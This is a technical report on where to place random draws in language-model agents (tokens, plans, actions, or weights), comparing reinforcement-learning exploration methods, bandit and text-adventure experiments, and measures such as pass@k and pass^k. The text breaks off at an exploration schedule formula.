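# Where to put randomness in an AI agent: tokens, plans or actions

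## Where a random draw can enter an agent's decisions

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model and tools, such as a search engine, a command line or a company's database, to carry out a task over many steps. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An ordinary program called the scaffold builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps its history. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together. That usage suits this report because a random choice can occur in either.

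Agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, partly because their designers deliberately include random draws. A random draw is a choice made by chance from a stated set of options with stated probabilities. A designer can place these draws at each token, at the plan or at the action. A plan is a description in words of what the agent intends to do, written before the actions that carry it out. An action is a complete step that affects the environment, such as a tool call, a command or a tap on a screen. Random draws are useful because an agent that always takes the option that looks best so far may never find a better one, and because repeating a failed attempt exactly is a waste. They also make a run harder to repeat, investigate or approve in advance.

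### One step, from context to reply

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves the customers of an online shop, following a written policy and using tools that read and change the shop's database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The scaffold assembles the context, which holds the policy, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model uses this context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The sampling code draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The resulting text usually contains some reasoning, often with a plan (look up the order, ask the customer to confirm, file the return), and then a tool call, a string of tokens that gives a function's name and arguments. The scaffold parses that string into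 an action and runs it. The environment replies, the scaffold adds the reply to the context, and the next step begins.

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, wrote the loop down in a compact form. Let $P_t$ be the prompt at step $t$, $C_t$ the model's completion, $a_t$ the action and $F_t$ the environment's feedback. Then

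$$C_t \sim \text{LLM}(\cdot \mid P_t), \qquad a_t = \text{parse}(C_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = (P_t, C_t, F_t).$$

The agent's probability of taking an action $a$ is therefore the total probability of all the completions that parse to it:

$$\pi(a \mid P_t) = \sum_{C:\ \text{parse}(C) = a} \text{LLM}(C \mid P_t).$$

Some completions parse to no valid action at all. In the experiments of Rahn and colleagues the interaction then stops.

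Research on training language models often uses "action" to mean a single token. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state follows with certainty because the program merely appends the token, so all the randomness is in the model's token probabilities. This description is exact for one completion but incomplete for an agent, whose environment also replies. In τ-bench, the environment's database is deterministic, but a second language model plays the customer, and its messages are sampled too. *ArCHer* (2024), which concerns training agents over several turns of dialogue, shows how to convert a decision process over whole utterances into an equivalent one over tokens, with the same policy in both. Moving between these two descriptions changes which options count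 as different without changing the agent's behaviour.

### The token draw and its temperature

The formula that turns scores into probabilities is the softmax, with a setting called temperature that flattens or sharpens the result. If $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing $v$ is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 0.5$ they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero the top token takes all the probability, and the limiting rule, always taking the most probable token, goes by the name of greedy decoding or temperature zero. Developers usually combine temperature with a filter on the set of options. Top-k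 keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and constrained decoding removes every token that would break a required format, such as the name of a tool that does not exist.

Sampling at a fixed temperature produces quite different amounts of randomness at different points in a run, depending partly on what the environment returns. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a pilot study of two tool-using agents in which the entropy of the token probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) often rose above its level at the original question after a tool's reply entered the context. Entropy fluctuated more after search results than after the output of a Python program.

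### Plans and actions as units of choice

The model directly draws only tokens, but there are two ways to get a random plan or action. The model can write one at a temperature above zero, so that many token draws together determine the result. Or the model can write several, and the scaffold's code can pick among them with a random-number generator. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses the second method for actions. The model lists candidate actions, and code gives each a score $s_a$, then draws one with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda s_a)$. This is the softmax again, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/T$ and complete actions as the options.

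Draws at each level use the same kind of machinery, but they differ in what the options are and how long one draw binds the agent. A drawn token stays in the context and can influence everything after it, but it commits the agent to very little, since the next few tokens can still change what the sentence says. A drawn action binds the agent for one exchange with the environment, although its effects may be permanent (a refund, once paid, is hard to take back). A drawn plan binds the agent for all the actions that come after it, perhaps the whole run, but only to the extent that they follow it. Later token draws may depart from a plan that is just a paragraph in the context, but code that checks each action against the plan will catch this. Work on code generation suggests that varying the plans helps more than varying the wording.

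The number of draws also differs by level. If a run has 40 actions and the model writes 300 tokens for each, sampling every token takes 12,000 draws. A scaffold that draws each action makes 40, and one that draws a plan at the start makes one.

Developers who rent a model cannot always choose freely among these places. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has rejected requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, and recommends guiding the model through prompting. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, users of OpenAI's GPT-5 quote a similar error message, according to which only the default temperature of 1 is available. On such models the provider controls the token draw, so developers who want to control randomness have to do so in the prompt or the scaffold. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a scaffold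 can no longer force a particular tool call or write the opening words of the model's answer. A scaffold that has drawn an action must therefore run it itself or instruct the model to take it, which doesn't guarantee that the model will.

### Differences that nobody chose

Unintended nondeterminism, meaning differences between runs that nobody chose, enters the step at two points. Numerical rounding and server load can slightly shift the computed scores, and the environment's reply can vary.

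In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, running every task five times with the temperature set to zero where users could change it. For all the models, success on a given task still varied a good deal from run to run. The agents tended to use similar types of action each time, but in a different order. Server noise does not account for all of this variation. The reasoning models have no temperature setting that users can change, so they ran at their providers' defaults, and some of their variation is presumably ordinary sampling. The simulated customer in one of the benchmarks is another source.

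Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the environment's effect by having the same Claude model, with the same scaffold, attempt the same command-line tasks under six limits on computing resources. Under the strictest limit, a momentary rise in memory use could make the cluster kill the agent's container, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks, compared with 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Much of that gain came from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, so it reflects a change in the task as well as fewer infrastructure errors. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic, but they did not quantify this. Besides token sampling, *On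 Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) lists tool execution and timing as reasons two runs diverge, and these environmental sources remain even if a designer removes every deliberate random draw.

### When the words vary and the action does not

Because the scaffold parses text into actions, and many texts parse to the same action, randomness in the tokens need not be randomness in what the agent does. A small example makes the difference measurable. Suppose the model can continue in four ways. Three are different phrasings that lead to action A, looking up the order, with probability 0.3 each. The fourth, with probability 0.1, leads to action B, filing the return at once. Entropy, in bits, is the sum of $-p \log_2 p$ over the options, and it is zero when the result is certain. For the text it is

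$$3 \times 0.3 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.3} + 0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.1} = 1.90 \text{ bits}.$$

For the action, where A has probability 0.9 and B 0.1, it is

$$0.9 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.1} = 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The remaining 1.43 bits affect only the wording. Because the text determines the action, the entropy of the text always equals the entropy of the action plus the average entropy of the wording given the action.

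Raising the temperature is a clumsy way to get more variety of action here. Even if it made all four phrasings equally likely, A would still have a probability of 0.75, and the action's entropy would be only 0.81 bits. Code that tosses a fair coin between A and B gives a full bit. Lowering the temperature to zero can select the less probable action, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each position. If the three phrasings of A have probabilities of 0.2 each, the one phrasing of B has 0.4, and each phrasing begins with a different token, greedy decoding produces B every time, although A has a total probability of 0.6.

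Some models that control robots write movements as tokens, and the same movement can be split into tokens in several ways. *TOAST* (2026) draws one of these tokenizations at random, with probability proportional to $P(t)^\alpha$, where $P(t)$ is the probability that a simple language model assigns to the tokenization $t$. The choice is nearly uniform when $\alpha$ is small and nearly certain when it is large. Every tokenization decodes to the same movement, so the draw adds entropy only to the tokens.

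In ordinary agents, the relation between token draws and actions shifts during a run, as Rahn and colleagues observed. Their agent, built on the open model Mixtral-8x7B, chose repeatedly between two buttons with noisy rewards and wrote a short thought before each choice. After every token of the thought, they let the model finish its answer 20 times and counted how often it chose the first button. At step 4 of their example run, the count changed as the thought grew, so individual tokens were helping to determine the action. At step 17 the count hardly changed, and the button stayed the same whatever the remaining draws did to the thought. They also raised the temperature in a version where both buttons had the same average reward. The agent still committed to one button much as before, until its text no longer parsed. This is one older model in a very simple task, and the step-by-step count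 comes from a single run, but the mechanism is the same as in the arithmetic above.

### Four standards for judging a draw

Exploration means trying options of uncertain value to find better ones. The first standard, exploration quality, is whether a draw leads the agent to options that differ in substance, and whether the agent finds good ones among them without using too many resources. The 1.43 bits of varied wording don't improve exploration quality unless the wording affects a later action.

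Reproducibility means being able to produce the same trajectory again. A trajectory is the full record of the model's text, its actions and the environment's responses in one run. One way to reproduce it is to fix the seed, the number from which a pseudo-random generator derives all its draws, and rerun the agent. This works only if everything else stays the same, and unintended differences between runs often prevent that. Another way, called replay, is to store the choices themselves and feed them back in.

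To audit an agent's decisions, a reviewer has to establish afterwards what options the agent had, with what probabilities, which it took and what happened as a result. A transcript alone is not enough to establish the result. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The transcript may also omit the draws. With Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, the thinking text comes back empty by default, and a developer who asks for it receives a summary. An auditor of such an agent therefore cannot inspect the token draws in its reasoning, but the developer can log a draw among plans or actions in the scaffold's own code, with its options and probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues note that compliance auditing also becomes harder when the agent's sequence of actions changes from run to run.

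Predictability, the fourth standard, is how well an observer can foresee what an agent will do before the run starts. It differs from reproducibility. An agent with a fixed seed on perfectly repeatable hardware will follow the same trajectory every time, but its first run may still delete a folder that nobody expected it to touch. Conversely, a scaffold that chooses between two approved suppliers by coin toss, and keeps no record of the toss, is not reproducible, but an observer can say in advance what may happen and how often. Rabanser and colleagues also separate consistency from predictability, though they use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Here it covers any forecast of what the agent will do, whoever makes it.

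### Counting successes over repeated runs

Two measures recur in the evidence on these standards. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the unbiased estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

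and one averages them over tasks. With 6 successes in 10 runs there are 45 ways to pick a pair of runs. Six pairs consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 0.87. Fifteen consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 0.33. Simply squaring the observed rate of 0.6 would give 0.36, which is on average a little too high, because the observed rate is itself an uncertain estimate.

Averaging across tasks can hide large differences between them. In the original τ-bench tests of 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the rate at which all eight attempts at a task succeed, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent was evidently dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which neither figure shows alone.

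Pass@k is relevant to exploration because it rises when attempts differ in ways that matter. It is useful in practice only where a test can identify the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm, as with code in a sandbox. For an agent that pays refunds, pass^k is the relevant measure, but it does not measure reproducibility. τ-bench checks the final state of the database and whether the customer received the required information, so eight successes may have come from eight different conversations. An agent that always fails a task scores zero on pass^k, even though its outcome is predictable. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues use a separate measure of outcome consistency, $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$ for a task with observed success rate $\hat{p}$. It equals 1 whether an agent always fails or always succeeds, and 0.04 for an agent with 6 successes in 10.

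## Random actions against one draw held for a whole episode in reinforcement learning

The question of where to put a random draw is older than language models. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and researchers have long compared making a fresh draw at every action with making a single draw that lasts a whole episode. An episode is one full attempt at the task, like one run of an agent. The program's policy is the rule that turns the current state of the environment into an action or probabilities over actions. The actions are usually small, such as one joystick movement in a video game or the forces on the joints of a simulated robot.

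### A fresh draw at every action

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent picks uniformly among all its actions, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, the action with the highest estimate has a probability of 0.925 and each of the others has 0.025, however low its estimate. Boltzmann choice applies a softmax to the estimated values, so the agent tries an action with a nearly top estimate much more often than one with a very low estimate. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces both methods to work from around 1990. Language-model agents such as DORA Explorer now use the same softmax rule to choose among the model's proposed actions.

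Neither method suits a robot whose actions are continuous forces. There the usual choice is Gaussian action noise, which adds a random amount to whatever the policy $\pi$ recommends in state $s_t$:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t) + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A variant called Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise correlates each $w_t$ with the one before, so a push in one direction tends to last for several steps.

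These methods have remained popular despite the many more sophisticated alternatives. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) gives three reasons for epsilon-greedy's popularity. It is simple. It explores in the same way whatever the agent has learned, so bad exploration cannot produce a bad policy that then explores even worse. It also leaves every sequence of actions possible, which the convergence proofs for classical algorithms require. But if there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, any particular sequence of $k$ exploratory ones has probability $(\epsilon/|\mathcal{A}|)^k$, which shrinks exponentially with $k$.

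### Twenty steps to the right

Suppose an agent stands at the left end of a corridor with a reward 20 steps to the right, and the episode ends after 20 steps. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step to choose left or right reaches the reward with probability $2^{-20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. An agent that flips the coin once and moves in that direction for the whole episode reaches it half the time.

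Learning can make the first agent worse. If it has already learned to prefer going left because of a small reward there, then under epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it goes right with probability 0.05 at each step. Its chance of going right 20 times in a row is about $10^{-26}$, so the successful sequence is possible but too unlikely to occur in practice.

The figure of one half depends on the corridor being straight. If the corridor has a right-angle bend in the middle, an agent that draws one direction for the whole episode will never reach the end. The outcome therefore depends on what the agent holds as well as how long it holds it. It can hold a single action or a whole policy, which may go right in one place and up in another.

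Dabney and colleagues tried the more modest option, holding an action. Their method, εz-greedy, explores with probability $\epsilon$ as before, but draws a duration $n$ along with the action and repeats it $n$ times. The probability of a duration is proportional to $n^{-2}$, so most repeats are short and a few are very long. In the corridor with the tempting reward on the left, a single draw at the first step succeeds if it chooses to move right (probability 0.05) and lasts at least 20 steps (probability about 0.031), which happens in about one try in 640.

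They also ran it on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a strong game-playing agent that already used epsilon-greedy. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play, the median score rose from 16.44 to 17.77. The average shortfall from human level across all 57 games fell from 0.102 to 0.077, counting games at or above human level as zero. A rival method that rewards the agent for novelty did better on some of the hardest games but lowered the median to 11.14.

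Repeating an action works when the action has much the same effect in every state. When Dabney and colleagues shuffled the effects of the two actions separately for each state in a grid, εz-greedy did no better than epsilon-greedy. They also expected trouble in mazes with frequent turns and in rooms full of mines. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that drawing durations from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those with a lot of physical contact. Basing the duration on the state's novelty worked better.

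### One value estimate per episode

DQN, the deep Q-network that learned Atari games from the screen image, estimates the total future reward $Q(s, a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$ and explores by epsilon-greedy. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gave the network several output "heads", each with its own estimate of $Q$. The program draws one head at random at the start of each episode and takes the action that head rates highest until the episode ends. The heads start from different random weights and learn towards separate targets, so their estimates can differ in states the agent has seldom visited. If one head happens to predict a high reward to the right, the agent goes right to explore in episodes that use that head. The idea goes back to Thompson sampling, a 1933 rule that draws a belief in proportion to its plausibility and acts as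 though it were true.

Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of $N$ states much like the corridor, with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. For exploration without commitment, a conservative lower bound on the expected learning time is $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes, which for $N = 31$ is again just over a million. They compared a version that kept one head for the whole episode with a version that had the same heads and training but drew a new head at every step. The first coped well as the chain grew. The second failed on long chains, as did epsilon-greedy and a majority vote of the heads. Since the two versions differed only in how long a draw lasted, this is unusually clean evidence that holding a draw for the episode matters, at least on a problem designed to require it.

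On 49 Atari games the advantage was smaller. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average, but its peak scores were roughly the same as DQN's. Osband and colleagues suggest that dithering does so well there because in many of these games the best route always includes small rewards, so the agent seldom has to go long without one. When Dabney and colleagues added heads to the stronger R2D2, the median score rose only from 16.44 to 16.62.

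### Perturbing the weights once per episode

Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, did without the extra heads. They added Gaussian noise directly to the network's weights $\theta$ at the start of each episode,

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

and kept the perturbed weights $\tilde\theta$ until it ended. With action noise, an agent that returns to the same state will usually do something different there. With perturbed weights and no other noise it does the same thing each time, and what it does depends on the state, so the single draw produces something like a slightly different player for that episode. For DQN and for DDPG (a method for continuous actions), the unperturbed network then learns from the recorded experience. Both can learn from data that another policy collected, so this needs no correction.

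The difficulty is to know how much noise to add. A given $\sigma$ may hardly affect one network and wreck another, and the effect changes as the network learns. Plappert and colleagues dealt with differences between layers by normalising the activations, so that one scale could serve for all of them. To set that scale they measured what the noise did to the actions. If $d(\pi, \tilde\pi)$ is the distance between the normal and perturbed policies and $\delta$ is the target, then

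$$\sigma_{k+1} = \begin{cases} 1.01\,\sigma_k & \text{if } d(\pi, \tilde\pi) \le \delta, \\ \sigma_k / 1.01 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the Atari experiments this adjustment came every 50 steps, so doubling the noise took about 70 adjustments, or 3,500 steps.

For DQN the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the target is the divergence that epsilon-greedy would itself produce:

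$$\delta = -\log\left(1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, $\delta$ is about 0.078. For DDPG, the distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two policies' actions, and the target is the standard deviation of the baseline's Gaussian noise. Both methods therefore disturb the actions by about the same amount, which makes the comparison fair in that respect, but they differ in whether the disturbance persists.

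#### What happened on Atari

The Atari test covered 21 games, with 40 million frames of training and three seeds. The baselines were ordinary DQN and a two-headed DQN, since the weight-noise version needed a second head for its policy. In both, $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps. The weight-noise agent also kept a little epsilon-greedy, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, so that an unlucky perturbation could not leave it stuck. These are some of the final median scores, with exploration switched off:

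| Game | DQN with epsilon-greedy | DQN with weight noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frostbite | 250 | 1,310 |
| Enduro | 1,094 | 1,672.5 |
| Bank Heist | 510 | 805 |
| Breakout | 406 | 390.5 |
| Freeway | 32 | 31.5 |
| Wizard of Wor | 2,350 | 1,850 |
| Solaris | 720 | 400 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Weight noise finished ahead in eight of the 21 games and epsilon-greedy in eleven, and they tied at zero in the other two. That count slightly understates how well weight noise did, because six of its eleven losses were by 5% or less, while its wins ranged from 7% in Seaquest to a factor of five in Frostbite. Still, the results are more mixed than Plappert and colleagues suggest when they describe weight noise as often better and otherwise comparable. They relied mainly on learning curves measured with exploration still on, when the epsilon-greedy agent was making a tenth of its moves at random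 and the weight-noise agent only a hundredth. That difference must account for some of the gap. They name Freeway as a game where consistency helps, yet the two methods score practically the same there with the noise off. Weight noise did usually start learning sooner.

#### What happened with simulated robots

For continuous control, Plappert and colleagues compared weight noise in DDPG with Gaussian noise, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise and no noise. On seven tasks with frequent rewards, weight noise clearly helped in one, HalfCheetah, where the agent controls a two-legged runner. With the other methods, the agent soon learned to flip onto its back and wriggle forward, and it kept doing that. With weight noise, it started the same way but then found a better way to move. On the other six tasks, action noise and no noise both did about as well as weight noise, so those tasks are a poor test of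 exploration.

They then tried five tasks that give no reward until the agent has made real progress. In two of them, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, only weight noise led to a successful policy, because agents with action noise never encountered a reward. This was true even of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, so making the noise smoother over time was not enough. A double pendulum was easy even without noise. In a sparse version of HalfCheetah, the agent found the reward but never learned to get it reliably, and every DDPG configuration failed at a task of swimming to targets.

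Weight noise also beat bootstrapped DQN on the chain, but Plappert and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The best policy on the chain is to go right in every state, which a random change to the weights can easily produce. Such a change is much less likely to produce a policy that takes a different action in each state.

### What an agent gives up by holding its draw

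An agent that holds its draw for a whole episode can reach distant states, but each trial takes longer. A bad perturbation wastes the entire episode, and an agent with perturbed weights that walks into a wall will do so again each time it returns to the same spot. Dabney and colleagues mention that an agent could run into a wall for thousands of steps. With independent noise, a mistake usually lasts one step, and the agent tries many small departures from its policy in a single episode. This uses time better when rewards are frequent and good solutions lie close to what the agent already does. Independent noise does not suit every kind of fine work, though. Karino, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise*, point out that a fresh disturbance at each step makes precise positioning difficult.

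Outside a simulator, the guarantee that every action stays possible is also a risk. Amin and colleagues note that random exploration can lead a robot to select unsafe actions repeatedly. Suppose an agent has ten tools, one of which deletes files, and it never rates deletion as the best action. Under epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it still calls that tool with probability 0.01 at each step, so over 40 actions it has about a one-in-three chance of deleting something ($1 - 0.99^{40} = 0.33$). Holding one draw for the whole episode doesn't remove the danger, since the drawn policy may be destructive, but a developer could test that single policy in a sandbox before letting it act.

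Held draws are easier to record as well. For bootstrapped DQN with ten heads, the log needs one number from 1 to 10 per episode. For weight noise, it needs a seed, the noise scale and a copy of the network. This is enough to reproduce the episode if the environment is deterministic and the agent makes no other random choices. The record is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the agent was trying to do, because the effect of changing a million weights is clear only after running the network, whereas a choice such as "go right for 30 steps" can be understood by reading it.

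### Weight noise in language models

Sampling tokens at a fixed temperature resembles action noise, with a separate draw at each small step. Changing the temperature also leaves the tokens ranked in the same order, so the model's second choice can never become more likely than its first. Changing the weights can reorder them, and a change that lasts for a whole answer affects every token in a related way. Since 2025 several research teams have tried this in training, mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. There, a model writes a group of solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that passed. If all the solutions pass or all fail, the widely used algorithm GRPO gets no signal from that problem, so variety within the group is valuable.

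Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, applied Plappert's method almost unchanged, perturbing the weights before the model writes and keeping them fixed for the full solution. They found gains in pass@256, though fixed noise lowered success when the model had only a few attempts. They argue that the benefit grows with the length of the reasoning, but the evidence is thin, because most of it comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. On AIME 2025, which had the second-longest answers of the four benchmarks compared, the gain over the best training temperature was under one percentage point.

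The experiment in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) is more informative because it varies the number of draws. The researchers trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with 16 solutions to each problem. In one version, a single perturbed copy of the model wrote all the solutions for a batch of problems. In another, called C3PO, four perturbed copies each wrote four solutions per problem. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the success rate on a single attempt was 42.99% for ordinary GRPO, 42.73% with one copy and 44.04% with four. A baseline that raised the temperature when the model's entropy fell scored 41.47%. The standard errors are about half a point, so a one-point gain in a single run would be weak evidence, but the researchers repeated GRPO and C3PO with three seeds. C3PO scored higher each time,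 by 0.89 points on average ($p = 0.027$).

Holding a draw did not help when every solution in the comparison shared it. Weight noise could not replace token sampling either. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave each solution its own perturbed copy of the model and decoded greedily, training became unstable, so their successful version uses both weight noise and token sampling. C3PO learns a separate noise scale for each weight during training. With equal noise on every weight, its score fell to 42.12%, below plain GRPO. Karino and colleagues had already suspected that equal noise in all directions would be inefficient in large networks. In theory, C3PO needs hardly more computation than GRPO, but each training step took about one and a half times as long because current software is inefficient at running several versions of a model at once.

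Noise can also enter the weights as a by-product of compression. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and *QeRL* (2025) reports that the resulting rounding errors raised the entropy of the model's token choices and sped up learning. Rounding alters the model in the same way every time, so QeRL also adds random Gaussian noise, with a fresh draw for each forward pass. During generation each forward pass yields one token, so the timing of this weight noise is closer to that of action noise than to that of Plappert's method.

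Evolution strategies explore only by perturbing a model's weights. The program makes many perturbed copies of the model, scores each on the task, and moves the original towards the perturbations that scored best. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies this to models with billions of parameters and reports strong results on several benchmarks. Those results are surprising given an earlier theoretical analysis that the paper cites. Vemula and colleagues (2019) found that the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of weights when exploring through weights. When exploring through actions, it grows with the fourth power of the length of the task, so a task twice as long needs 16 times as much exploration.

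Part of the explanation may be that the copies do not have to perform well. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs in which every perturbed copy did worse than its parent while the parent steadily improved. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the parent solves 50% of its problems, a copy with one change to its weights solves 44%, and a copy with the opposite change solves 40%. Both changes are harmful at full size, but the first is less so, and if the score follows a parabola between these points, one eighth of the first change would raise it to about 50.1%. The draws are useful here because the program averages over many of them before it changes the model. An agent that had to act on just one of those copies for a whole episode would do worse than with no draw.

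## Drawing among whole actions in bandit and text-adventure tests

A scaffold that draws among complete actions makes a new draw at every step, as epsilon-greedy does. But a language model proposes the options, so most of them make some sense in the situation, which a random push on a joystick rarely does. Researchers have tested such draws mainly in text-adventure games, where the agent types commands, and in the multi-armed bandit, a much simpler problem.

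### Five buttons, one better than the rest

In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among K buttons (or "arms", after the slot machine). Each button gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the result of the button it pressed. A common hard version has five buttons, one that gives a point with probability 0.6 and four that give a point with probability 0.4. Pressing a button never changes what the buttons will do later, so the agent needs to explore but not to plan.

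Researchers score the agent by its regret, the expected reward it gives up by not always pressing the best button. If $\mu_a$ is the payout probability of button $a$, $\mu^*$ the highest of these and $N_a$ the number of times the agent presses button $a$ in $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{a} (\mu^* - \mu_a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a].$$

In the five-button version, each wrong press adds 0.2 to the agent's regret. Over 500 rounds, an agent that presses at random is wrong four times in five and ends with a regret of 80, while one that never presses the best button ends with 100. A suffix failure is a run in which the agent never presses the best button in the second half. More rounds would probably not help such an agent, because it has stopped gathering evidence about that button.

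Two classical algorithms handle the problem well by tracking uncertainty. Thompson sampling counts the successes $s$ and failures $f$ of each button, draws a value for each button from the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+s, 1+f)$, and presses the button with the highest value. A button with fewer presses has a wider distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw. UCB (upper confidence bound) makes no random draws and presses the button with the highest $\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{1/n_a}$, where $\hat\mu_a$ is the button's average payout so far and $n_a$ is the number of times it has been pressed.

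*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this problem with up to 32 prompt designs, and the models generally did badly. With the most basic prompt and temperature zero, GPT-4 had a suffix failure in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. In 100-round runs, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the rate only from 50% to 40%, a difference of one run in ten. The only configuration that explored properly was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average, and an instruction to reason before answering. It ran at temperature zero, so its exploration came from the reasoning and the summary rather than from deliberately random token sampling.

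### From a list of candidates to one action

Those models are now old, but Gurjar and colleagues found the same failure in Llama-3.1 8B and built DORA Explorer to correct it. DORA Explorer runs several steps, ending with the softmax draw among candidate actions described earlier, with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda s_a)$.

In the text-adventure version, the model first reads the history and outputs either GREEDY or EXPLORE. The prompt limits EXPLORE to cases where the model is stuck in a loop or unsure what to do next. After GREEDY, the agent takes the action that the model writes at temperature zero. After EXPLORE, the model sets $\lambda$, with lower values making the draw closer to uniform, and lists 20 possible actions in a single reply, because 20 separate requests would tend to return the same action. The scaffold then removes any action that the agent has already taken at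 the same observation.

The code scores the remaining candidates from the probabilities of their tokens. For a candidate $a$, let $\mu(a)$ be the average log-probability of its tokens and $\sigma^2(a)$ the variance of those log-probabilities. The code rescales each quantity so that it runs from 0 to 1 across the list (written with a tilde) and combines them:

$$s_a = \alpha\,\tilde\mu(a) - (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\sigma^2(a), \qquad \alpha = 0.8.$$

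The average favours commands that are likely under the model. The variance term penalises commands in which some tokens are much less likely than the rest. Gurjar and colleagues found that such commands were often malformed.

Suppose three candidates remain. "Open fridge" has the highest average and the lowest variance, so it scores 0.8. "Take knife" is halfway on both and scores 0.3, while "eat table" has the lowest average and the highest variance and scores −0.2. With $\lambda = 2.5$, the median value that the models chose when exploring, their probabilities are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. With $\lambda = 10$, "open fridge" gets 0.99, and with $\lambda = 0$ all three are equally likely.

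This score measures how plausible a command looks to the model, not how much reward it is likely to bring. DORA Explorer has no equivalent of Thompson sampling's counts, except to the extent that the model considers the history when it assigns probabilities. It also needs access to log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. The list of candidates is itself randomly generated, at a temperature of 0.7, so a log of the final draw records the odds among the listed actions but not how likely each action was to be listed.

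### How close a high temperature comes

For the bandit, where exploration is most useful early on, Gurjar and colleagues replaced the model's choices with a schedule that raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 40:

$$\lambda(t) = 40 \cdot \frac{e^{5t/T} - 1}{e^{5} - 1}.$$

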